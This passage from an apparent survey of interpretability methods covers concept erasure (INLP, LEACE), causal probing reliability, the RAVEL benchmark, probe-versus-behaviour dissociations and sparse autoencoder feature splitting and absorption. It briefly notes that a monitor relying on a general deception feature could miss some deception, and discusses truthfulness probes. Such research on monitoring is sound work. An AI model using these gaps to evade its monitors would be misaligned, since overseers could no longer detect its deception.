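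This procedure can erase too much when concepts are correlated. Suppose opinions of food and service have orthogonal directions and agree in 90% of reviews, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the first service probe is the standard linear discriminant, it responds almost only to service, and its projection removes nearly all of the service direction. But reviews with good service still have better food on average, so the average activations of the two classes still differ by about 0.72, almost entirely along the food direction. The next probe detects this difference and its projection removes it, so neither opinion remains after two rounds.

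In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT, a 2018 language model, relies on to predict words. They erased one property at a time from its last layer and measured how often it still predicted the correct word. In their main experiment, the input included the word to be predicted, so accuracy before erasure was 94%. As a control, they removed as many random directions as INLP had removed.

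| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
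| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need at that point. A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, yet erasing this information slightly improved the model's predictions. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used it. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasure harmed the predictions, although six cases are too few to establish much.

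The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. Erasing them removed 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 entries, and removing any 738 directions leaves very little to predict words with. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words hidden from the model, accuracy was 4.67% whether they erased grammatical relations or removed random directions.

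They also tested whether INLP had removed anything besides its target. They gave the model the true labels of the erased property and retrained the final step that chooses the word. For fine parts of speech, accuracy returned to 92.7%, which they take as evidence that the erased property accounts for the damage. For grammatical relations, it reached only 73.8%, so the erasure had evidently removed other information too. However, the test can miss damage to correlated concepts. In the restaurant reviews, the service label also predicts the food label 90% of the time, so giving the model the service label would repair most of the damage to food as well.

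### One formula for linear erasure

*LEACE* (2023), whose name stands for least-squares concept erasure, rests on a proof that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier can predict the concept from the activations better than a constant guess.
- Every class has the same average activation.
- No entry of the activation has any covariance with the label.

A linear classifier's average score over a class's examples equals its score for their average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, they therefore get the same average score, and the proof shows that the classifier then does no better than one that ignores the activations.

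Many linear edits make the class averages equal. LEACE uses the one that moves the activations least, measured by the average squared distance:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the directions that covary with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, the formula simplifies to

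h′ = h − [w·(h − μ)/(w·d)] d

where d is the difference between the class averages and w contains the weights of the standard linear discriminant. LEACE thus uses a filter to read how much of the concept is present and subtracts that amount of the pattern.

LEACE works very well on overlapping directions if the labels are uncorrelated. When the directions have a cosine of 0.8 and there is hardly any noise, d is u and w is the readout unaffected by food, so LEACE removes the service term and leaves the food term unchanged. An ordinary projection along u also removes the service term, but it shortens food's contribution to the activation from 1 to 0.6.

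If the service and food labels are correlated, satisfying the guarantee requires removing some information about food. Suppose the labels agree in 90% of reviews. If a linear score of the edited activations still equaled the food label, it would average 0.9 for reviews with good service and 0.1 for the rest. The score would then predict service, which the guarantee rules out. Every linear edit that satisfies the guarantee must therefore remove the part of the food label that service predicts. In this example, the remaining part accounts for 36% of the label's variance.

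The table shows the food component before and after LEACE, with orthogonal directions and no noise.

| Service | Food | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | good | 1 | 0.6 |
| good | bad | 0 | −0.4 |
| bad | good | 1 | 1.4 |
| bad | bad | 0 | 0.4 |

Both classes of service now average 0.5. A threshold at 0.5 still separates good food from bad, but 90% of the reviews lie at 0.6 or 0.4, where a little noise can move them across the threshold. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the accuracy of the best linear food probe falls from nearly 100% to about 80%.

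A researcher can avoid this loss by fitting LEACE to reviews in which food and service are uncorrelated. The edit then removes only the service direction, but a classifier for natural reviews can still guess the service from the food. To prevent anyone from inferring a person's gender, a researcher has to remove everything that predicts it. But removing correlated concepts confounds a test of whether a model uses its representation of gender.

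The guarantee covers only linear classifiers, but the layers after the edited one are nonlinear. It also applies only to the distribution for which the researcher computed the averages.

### More than one subspace for the same concept

Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, tested how well LEACE and four other methods isolate a concept on new data. Each method finds a subspace, a set of directions that is supposed to contain the concept. They trained classifiers inside and outside it and measured four properties:

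| Measure | Question for a service subspace |
|---|---|
| Retention | How well can a classifier predict service from inside the subspace? |
| Leakage | How well can a classifier predict service from what lies outside? |
| Purity | How badly does a classifier predict food from inside? |
| Interference | How badly does a classifier predict food after the subspace is gone? |

If the subspace is ideal, a classifier that uses only the activations inside it can predict the service as well as one that uses the full activations, but can predict the food no better than chance. A classifier that uses only what lies outside the subspace can still predict the food as well as one that uses the full activations, but does no better than chance on the service. Studies that only probe a concept usually measure retention, and studies of erasure usually measure leakage and interference.

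In BERT's representations of short biographies, labelled with two genders and 28 professions, the weights of a logistic regression and the LEACE subspace each captured gender as well as the full activation did. But when Naowarat and colleagues removed the logistic regression's direction, classifiers could still recover much of the gender information from the rest, whereas removing the LEACE subspace left almost none. BERT therefore encodes gender redundantly, and different subspaces can each be enough to predict it. Conclusions based on the angles between one accurate gender direction and other directions may not hold for another, equally accurate gender direction.

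Selectivity also depended on which concept was erased. Removing the gender subspace, a single direction, did not make profession harder to predict, but removing LEACE's profession subspace, which has many more directions, made gender less readable. Researchers who claim that two concepts are separate therefore have to state which one they erased.

They then compared all five methods on HuBERT, a model trained on recordings of speech, with 39 speech sounds and the speaker's identity as the concepts. They used three separate sets of recordings, one each for estimating the subspaces, training the classifiers and testing them. The two methods that use classifier weights had the best retention but very high leakage. Methods based on class averages leaked less, though the speaker subspaces they found sometimes also contained information about the speech sounds. These results are roughly what we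 would expect from the difference between filters and patterns. LEACE, which uses both, did best overall.

LEACE nevertheless leaked information on the new recordings, especially about speakers. The subspaces came from 40 speakers and the tests used 40 others. Estimating the subspace from the tested speakers brought leakage down to its minimum, so the original subspace had generalised poorly. An erasure can therefore be perfect on the data it was fitted to and still be incomplete on new data. Training on 1,172 speakers helped only a little at the same number of dimensions. Larger subspaces captured speaker identity better but also picked up more information about the speech sounds, so erasing one concept more completely can also remove more of another.

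### Completeness against selectivity in BERT

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared methods that erase a concept with methods that replace it. They hid the verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door" and had BERT predict either "lock" or "locks". The methods were meant to erase or replace the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") without affecting that of the noun just before the verb ("keys").

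They trained separate classifiers, called validation probes, to judge the edits. Suppose an edit is meant to change the subject from singular to plural. Its completeness is the probability p that the validation probe then gives to "plural". If an edit is meant to erase number altogether, the probe should be undecided, so

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

Selectivity comes from the validation probe for the other noun. It is 1 minus the change in that probe's prediction, divided by the largest change possible. For example, if the probe gave "keys" a 90% probability of being plural before the edit and 70% after it, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9, or 0.78. Canby and colleagues combine the two measures into one by their harmonic mean:

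reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity/(completeness + selectivity)

A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. This matters because doing nothing to the activations is perfectly selective.

| Method in BERT's last layer | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it pushes each activation across their boundaries, whereas INLP only projects it onto them. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses a probe with a hidden layer. It moves every entry of the activation slightly up or down, in whichever direction makes the probe more likely to predict the opposite grammatical number. Gradient methods like FGSM were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was better in layers 10 to 12.

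The gap between AlterRep and INLP is surprising because both methods are built from the same classifiers. A completeness of 0.33 means that after INLP the validation probe still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 83% on average. Canby and colleagues plausibly suggest that the validation probes were never trained on anything like an erased activation, since no English sentence has a subject without number. An edited activation for "boy", however, can resemble a real one for "boys". INLP's low score could therefore partly reflect high-confidence predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

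The completeness test also differs from the one that INLP and LEACE aim to pass. Those methods try to prevent any new linear classifier trained on the edited activations from recovering the concept, whereas Canby and colleagues don't retrain their validation probes after the edit. They argue that a fixed probe is more relevant to interpretability because the aim is to learn what the existing model does with the edited activation, and that model isn't retrained either.

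Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective, a trade-off that Canby and colleagues call inherent. In the simple model of the reviews, though, adding u to a review with bad service changes the service completely and nothing else. The difficulty is finding u, because the difference between class averages in correlated reviews is u + 0.8v, and adding that also raises the food by 0.8. Canby and colleagues deliberately left the natural correlations in the data for the intervention probes, because researchers often can't remove them in practice. Some of the lost selectivity may come from those correlations, and some from concepts that BERT doesn't represent along straight lines.

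The experiments cover one model, one grammatical task and one concept that should have stayed unchanged. Edits with higher reliability generally had more effect on BERT's choice of verb, which gives the measures some support. Without edits, BERT chose correctly 98.6% of the time. At most edit strengths, AlterRep made it choose incorrectly almost every time, as one would expect if BERT relies on the subject's number.

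### Moving Paris to Asia

A researcher can also judge side effects by the model's answers. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for this that covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has at least four attributes, such as a city's country, continent and language.

Suppose a researcher claims to have found the directions for "continent" in Llama 2 7B, an open language model. To test this, the researcher runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the part of the activation along those directions with the corresponding part from a sentence about Tokyo. If the claim is right, the answer changes from Europe to Asia. With the same replacement, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". Because the inserted values come from a real sentence, they are more likely to be ones the model can produce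 on its own.

The Cause score is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes as it should. The Iso score is the share in which the other attributes stay the same, and the final score is the average of the two. The table gives this average for held-out entities, such as cities, and for held-out prompts.

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5% | 39.5% |
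| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Distributed alignment search | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| The same, trained on both scores | 60.1% | 65.6% |

These scores are less impressive than they may seem, because an edit that changed nothing would average about 50%. Huang and colleagues mostly use questions that the model already answers correctly, so such an edit would get an Iso score of 1 and a Cause score of 0. The probe barely matches that average. Distributed alignment search does better because it adjusts a set of directions until replacing the content along them produces the desired answer, instead of learning to predict labels. The best version in the table also learns to keep the other answers unchanged.

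As in BERT, the trade-off depended on the size of the edit. Larger subspaces generally had higher Cause scores and lower Iso scores. The layer also mattered. For a city's country, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

No method could change a city's country without also affecting its language, or its latitude without its longitude. The first failure might not be a flaw in the methods, since a model edited to place Paris in Japan should probably also predict that people there speak Japanese. That reasoning doesn't apply to latitude and longitude, which are only weakly correlated. Both are measured in degrees, though, so the model may store them in a shared format. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the cause lies in the model.

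Some later papers compare their own measures with RAVEL's. Canby and colleagues call RAVEL broadly analogous to their own framework, but note that RAVEL needs matched pairs of inputs. Naowarat and colleagues found the same trade-off between containing a concept and excluding others. They designed their measures for models that don't generate text, to which RAVEL doesn't apply. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) applies RAVEL's kind of replacement to directions for a person's year of birth, with distributed alignment search as the reference. It argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour directions that fail this test.

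### When probe scores and behaviour come apart

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features raise a probe's score and which determine the next token in two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They replaced parts of each model with sparse features that are easier to follow. For each prompt, they drew one graph of the features that lead to the probe's score and another of those that lead to the next token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, or in both. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

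| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, most of the probe's score depends on features that don't affect the next token. For truthfulness, the separation is much weaker, and features that affect both the score and the next token contribute most. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the probe's own features left the truthfulness score unchanged, so this model shows no such separation for truthfulness.

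Palit and colleagues take these results as evidence that a model represents concepts and produces text with separate machinery, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. They sorted the features by their influence on one outcome or the other, so some separation was built in. The next token may also have little to do with the concept. After a report that quotes an insult, the next token might be "removed", but a feature that recognises the insult could still affect what the model writes two sentences later.

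*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) found a smaller but similar difference for a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B. The study broke down the probe's direction into sparse autoencoder features. The features that best matched the direction overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers. Removing features from both groups reversed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features important only to the probe and 1% for random ones. The probe's weights did not show which of its features the model used.

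Researchers also find directions that predict a behaviour but don't control it. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a linear probe could predict whether a model's arithmetic was correct, but steering along the probe's direction didn't reliably improve accuracy. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions. The probe's confidence about a question had almost no correlation (−0.002) with the effect of steering on it. Erasing the concept with LEACE lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, which the paper presents as evidence that the signal isn't merely correlational. But LEACE also partly removes other concepts that correlate with its target, so accuracy may have fallen because the model needed one of those.

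Failed steering is hard to interpret because the edit may have been a bad one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) therefore first tested whether steering at the point where the model states its answer could change that answer. It did so in none of 400 cases, so the paper draws no conclusion about whether the model used the signal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a different obstacle. In one test, the model never answered truthfully before the edit, so the experiment could detect only an increase in truthfulness.

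A probe's scores and a model's behaviour do sometimes move together. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steered models along a probe's direction while they played economic games, which shifted how much risk they took. Adding a vector along a probe's weights automatically raises its score, so the fact that the score rose with the steering proves little on its own. The more informative result is that risky choices had higher scores than safe ones at every steering strength.

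Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found vectors that made models perform a task even though the task's answer could not be read from the activations. It decoded the activations with the model's own output layer rather than a probe trained for each task, so a trained probe might have found the answer.

### Checking side effects with further probes

Canby and colleagues' selectivity scores, like Naowarat and colleagues' measures, depend on classifiers for the concepts that an edit should leave unchanged. This makes the argument partly circular. Researchers use edits because a probe's score may reflect several concepts, but they then check the edits with other probes, which may have the same defect.

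As with Harding's control condition, a food probe that also responds to service can give a false alarm. It can also hide real damage. Suppose the directions u and v are orthogonal, and an edit adds u + 0.8v, the average difference between good and bad service in correlated reviews. This makes the service good but also raises the food by 0.8. A validation probe with the weights v − 0.8u has the score N − 0.8T. Reviews with good food score 0.2 or 1 and reviews with bad food score 0 or −0.8, so the probe's AUROC for food is 1. But the edit changes its score by

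(v − 0.8u)·(u + 0.8v) = 0.8 − 0.8 = 0

The edit is perfectly selective when measured with this probe. A researcher could easily end up with such a probe in practice by taking the food direction and projecting out a service direction estimated from correlated reviews.

Canby and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They trained the validation probes on sentences that the intervention probes never used, and sampled those sentences so that the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent. This prevents a validation probe from using one noun's number as a clue to the other's. Their ranking of methods was the same whether the validation probes were linear or had a hidden layer.

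Decorrelating the data does not solve the problems of overlapping directions and unlabelled concepts. Validation probes are also trained on natural activations, but an edit may produce activations unlike any natural ones.

A researcher can avoid circularity by testing the validation probe on rewritten reviews, as Klein does, before using it on edited activations. This test needs no further probe, but it depends on good rewrites.

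Measuring a model's behaviour avoids the need for validation probes. RAVEL checks whether the model still answers "French", and amnesic probing counts the words it predicts correctly. But these tests only detect changes that affect the model's output. An edit could destroy the model's assessment of the food without changing any answer, if no question depended on it. A changed answer also doesn't always mean that the edit touched more than its target, because answers can depend on one another. If an edit changes a city's country, for example, the model may correctly infer that the city's language has changed too.

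## Whether sparse features are more specific than probes

A probe learns from labels, so it also picks up whatever correlates with them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, and researchers hoped that each of its features would correspond to a single concept. If they did, someone tracking opinions of the service could look for the service feature instead of training a probe.

### How an SAE learns its features

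An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns an activation h into a long list of feature activations f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Because of the ReLU, a feature is inactive unless the encoder's reading is high enough. Each feature has two directions, one in the encoder for reading it and one in the decoder for writing it back. They play the same roles as the filter and the pattern in brain imaging. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

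‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on the total feature activation. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Top-K SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature activations.

A small example shows why sparsity should separate concepts. Let u and v be orthogonal unit vectors for good service and good food, so that a review praising only the service has activation u. A dictionary that contains u and v can reconstruct this activation with one active feature and a total activation of 1. If the dictionary instead contains (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2, the reconstruction takes both features and a total of 1.41. This second dictionary can't reconstruct v at all, because feature activations can't be negative. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the original directions, provided the concepts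 seldom occur together. Any one text contains few of the many concepts a model represents, so researchers expected SAEs to recover them even from superposition.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, confirmed this in a toy setting. They built activations from four orthogonal features that occurred independently. One feature occurred in 25% of examples and the other three in 5% each. An SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly.

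The same penalty discourages separate features when concepts occur together. If a review praises both the food and the service, the penalty on the activation u + v is 2 with separate features but only 1.41 with a merged feature along (u + v)/√2. An SAE with room for all three features can use the merged one whenever both opinions are good. The service feature is then active only for good service with bad food. If the opinions agree in 90% of reviews, its AUROC for service is 0.55. The merged feature reaches 0.95, so a researcher looking for the best service feature would choose it. But the merged feature is zero whenever the food is bad, which gives it a nuisance sensitivity of 1 on balanced reviews. Correlations in the data can therefore affect an SAE's features even though it learns without labels. *Tree SAE* (2026) calls this problem feature composition.

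### Feature splitting

One concept can also be spread across several features, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin and colleagues found two features for words that begin with L in an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. One was active on words starting with a lowercase l and the other on words starting with a capital L. In earlier work, larger SAEs divided a feature for mathematics into features for algebra, geometry and other branches.

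To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues trained probes on only the k most useful SAE features. They scored each probe by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words flagged by the probe that begin with L) and recall (the share of words beginning with L that the probe flags). If adding another feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that feature as part of a split. Splits were more common in sparser SAEs.

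Chanin and colleagues don't regard splitting as a serious problem, since the parts are easy to find and someone may want to distinguish upper from lower case, but it matters more for specificity. If the target is "begins with L" and the nuisance is case, changing only the case switches the upper-case and lower-case features on or off. Neither feature is specific to the letter, although their sum is. *Tree SAE* gives an example in which the SAE has features for "punctuation mark and comma" and "punctuation mark and question" but no general feature for punctuation marks. Such splitting gets worse as the SAE gets larger.

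### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, a feature seems to represent a general concept but stays inactive on some examples because a more specific feature activates in its place. Chanin and colleagues studied this with first letters, where the correct label is never in doubt. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation at the word. One SAE feature appeared to detect words that begin with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that specific word was active instead.

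The "short" feature also carried some of the missing information. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with a probe for "begins with S", about a fifth of the main feature's, but on "short" it was about five times as active as the main feature usually was, so it contributed about as much along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. Removing it had no significant effect when the researchers first took the probe's direction out of it, so the model was evidently using the absorbed part.

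The sparsity penalty causes absorption whenever one concept implies another. If p is the direction for "begins with S" and c is the direction for "short", again orthogonal, then every occurrence of "short" has the activation p + c, and c never occurs without p.

| Word | Activation | Total with features p and c | Total with features p and (p + c)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sand" | p | 1 | 1 |
| "short" | p + c | 2 | 1.41 |

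Both dictionaries rebuild every activation perfectly, and the second has a smaller penalty. To use the second dictionary, the SAE has to keep the first feature inactive on "short". An encoder direction of p − c does this, because its dot product with p is 1 and with p + c is 0. The feature's decoder direction is still p, so anyone who inspected only the decoder would see a perfect representation of "begins with S". Chanin and colleagues found this pattern when they changed their toy data so that one feature occurred only together with another. They also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's loss in this setting.

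A linear probe along p gives "short" the same score as "sand", since p·(p + c) = 1. It measures the total component along p, regardless of how the SAE would divide it. Absorption thus makes an SAE feature's response to the letter depend on the word, a kind of nuisance sensitivity that probes don't share. A test on words that don't begin with S would not detect this.

Chanin and colleagues measured how often absorption happens by finding words whose first letter a logistic probe identified correctly while all of the SAE's features for that letter were inactive. They counted such a word as a case of absorption only if one other feature mattered far more than the rest for the model's spelling and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly detects. It was above zero in every SAE they tested,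 including some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and it was higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure misses cases where several features share the absorbed part or where the main feature is only weakened, so it probably underestimates the rate. It also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, where the model has already moved information about the letter to a later position.

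No SAE feature matched the logistic probes on first letters. Very sparse SAEs tended to have features with high precision and low recall, while less sparse ones tended to have features with low precision and high recall. First letters are an unusual concept, so a feature for deception might not be absorbed equally often. But the conditions for absorption are common, because most broad concepts have narrower ones that imply them. A monitor that relied on a general deception feature could miss a kind of deception that has its own feature.

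### Different seeds

The features also depend on chance. The seed sets the random weights that training starts from, and different dictionaries can have almost the same loss. In the example of words that begin with L, an SAE with room for one more feature could split the letter by case or absorb it into the feature for a common word, and either would reduce the penalty. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee that its features are reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) call the features unstable but the subspaces reproducible. If that holds generally, a claim that a model has a service feature is partly a claim about the SAE used to find it.

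Logistic probes don't have this problem, because with a penalty on large weights there is only one best solution for a given set of data, but that solution depends on the size of the penalty. Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic probes for true and false statements with four settings of the penalty, all at least 98% accurate on the training data, and listed the 30 SAE features with the most weight in each probe. The overlap with the unpenalized probe's list (shared features divided by all features on either list) was 0.62 for a light penalty and 0.07 for the heaviest. So there may also be no single answer to which sparse features a probe relies on.

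### Four concepts in generated sentences

To compare SAEs and probes properly, researchers need texts with several known concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated such texts from a grammar, with 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence has labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labeled active, present, positive and science. In the main experiments, they varied the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training sentences from 0 to 1. The test sentences had no such correlation.

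They used two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and several kinds of SAE. These included ordinary ReLU and Top-K SAEs, and sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the difference between the activations of two sentences, so that a feature should represent a change in a concept. They also tested public SAEs trained on ordinary text. For comparison, they trained a logistic probe for each of the 11 possible labels.

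Their first measure is the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. For each label, they find the feature whose activation correlates most strongly with it in the training data, then measure that feature's correlation with the label on the test sentences. The MCC is the average of these test correlations over labels and concepts. A perfect set of features has an MCC of 1.

The MCC measures how closely a feature follows a concept, not whether it follows only that concept. In restaurant reviews where good and bad opinions are equally common and uncorrelated, the mixed score T + 0.4N has a correlation of 0.93 with the service label T. A feature that responds only to a random half of the reviews with good service has a correlation of 0.58. If ten features each respond to a different tenth of the reviews with good service, each has a correlation of 0.23. A low MCC can therefore result from a concept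 being split among features rather than from a feature mixing concepts.

Mueller and colleagues used four more measures to tell the two apart. They trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the features and recorded how important each feature was.

| Measure | High when |
|---|---|
| Disentanglement | each feature is important for only one concept |
| Completeness | each concept depends on only one feature |
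| Informativeness | a classifier can predict the concepts accurately from the features |
| Explicitness | a very simple classifier is enough |

Disentanglement and completeness are both 1 minus an entropy. For disentanglement, if R is the share of a feature's importance that belongs to each concept,

D = 1 + Σ R log R

With logarithms to base 4 for the four concepts, a feature that matters only for sentiment has a D of 1, and one that matters equally for all four has a D of 0. A feature with 90% of its importance for sentiment and 10% for domain has a D of 0.77. Completeness uses the same formula to measure how the importance for one concept is spread across features.

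### One concept per feature, but many features per concept

The probes had clearly higher MCCs than the SAEs until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached 0.9, after which their performance fell sharply. Sparse shift autoencoders stayed stable even at a correlation of 1. This advantage is plausible because they learn from changes between sentences, but it appears only when the two concepts are almost inseparable in the training data. Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised methods to anyone who already knows which concept to look for. The public SAEs did about as well as the best SAEs trained on the generated sentences, so training on texts built around the concepts helped little. In a second experiment, which correlated past tense with the passive voice, the public SAEs were much better at finding the past tense.

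All the SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but relatively low on completeness. So most features were important for one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. Probes limited to k features stopped improving at about k = 10 for most kinds of SAE, but were still improving between 10 and 50 for ReLU SAEs. Even simple binary concepts like tense weren't captured by a single feature.

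High disentanglement is limited evidence of specificity. It shows that a feature is important for predicting only one concept, but the feature can still respond to others, because its importance depends on which other features are available. Suppose a dictionary contains the mixed score T + 0.4N and a clean food feature N. A decision tree can predict the service perfectly by thresholding the mixed score at 0.7, and the food perfectly from N. The mixed score then has no importance for food, so its disentanglement is 1, even though a change in the food still moves it by 0.4.

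### Steering one concept and changing others

Mueller and colleagues next tested whether steering a single feature could change one concept without changing others. For each label, they took the feature that correlated best with it and set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. They added back what the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the steered feature differed. They then used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every label had changed.

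They define selectivity as the size of the change in the target label divided by the sum of the changes in the labels of other concepts. If steering towards the past tense changes the target label by 2 and the other labels by a total of 4, selectivity is 0.5. A value of 1 means the effect on the target equals the side effects combined. This measure differs from control-task selectivity and from the selectivity score in the BERT experiments. The table gives the average, with the best single feature in brackets.

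| SAE | Correlation in training data | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

These figures are low partly because they add up side effects on an average of eight labels from other concepts. A selectivity of 0.25 means that a typical side effect is about half as large as the intended effect, and 0.84 means about 15%. A single side effect can also count more than once, since a shift towards the past is also a shift away from the present. Even so, a side effect half as large as the intended effect is a lot for a feature that appeared to represent one concept. The correlation in the training data doesn't explain these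 side effects, since average selectivity was higher at a correlation of 0.9 than at 0.1 in four of the six comparisons.

Interactions between features don't explain it either. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once, the change in a label was almost exactly the sum of the changes from steering each feature separately, with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00. They call such features disjoint.

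Two features are additive if the effect of steering one doesn't depend on the other, but additive features can still be unselective. Suppose there are nine labels, and steering feature A or feature B changes that feature's own label by 2 and each of the other eight by 1. Both features have a selectivity of 2/8 = 0.25. If a researcher steers both, A's label changes by 3, which is the sum of 2 from A and 1 from B.

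Some of these results are unsurprising because a linear system is always additive. Mueller and colleagues trained the sparse shift autoencoders on the final layer, where the probes also read the effects. The edit and the readout are both linear there, so an R² of 1.00 is close to guaranteed. With the other SAEs, they steered in a middle layer. Additivity is more informative in that case because the edit passed through several nonlinear layers before the probes read its effects.

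The selectivity scores also depend on the final-layer probes, so they have the same circularity problem as other tests of side effects. Mueller and colleagues argue that the probes don't cause the measured side effects, because they were trained on sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated, and each predicted its own concept accurately and the others no better than chance. But a probe that computes the mixed score T + 0.4N would pass the same test with a threshold of 0.7, so some of the measured side effects may still come from the probes. Steering at five times the highest natural activation could add others by producing activations the model never has naturally.

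The study doesn't compare how selective SAEs and probes are, since Mueller and colleagues steered only SAE features. The closest comparison is RAVEL, where the sparse autoencoder and the linear probe scored almost equally. The generated sentences in Mueller and colleagues' study are also much simpler than ordinary text, and the study covers only four categorical concepts in two small models, which is a narrow basis for general conclusions.

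### Features that detect and features that control

A feature that detects a concept well may be the wrong one for steering the model. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which follow patterns in the text, from output features, which affect what the model writes. To score a feature, they multiply its decoder direction by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token, and take the 20 tokens with the highest values. The input score is the share of the feature's strongest activations that fall on one of these tokens. For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience," and measure how much the probability of the highest-ranked of these tokens rises.

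Few of the 6,800 features from Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had both a high input score and a high output score. Early layers had mostly input features and late layers mostly output features, while features in the middle layers scored low on both. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent text about a girl's hair.

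This could account for part of Mueller and colleagues' result, because they used a middle layer and chose features by their correlation with input labels. They therefore repeated the experiment with features chosen by their estimated effect on the final-layer probes. The effects were much larger, but selectivity was generally slightly lower. A feature that strongly affects its target can also strongly affect other concepts, so choosing features with larger effects doesn't by itself make control more specific.

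Feature splitting is another reason a single feature may steer poorly. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing features only by their statistical association with a behaviour was not the best method. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe tended to steer about equally well, and the paper suggests using them together.

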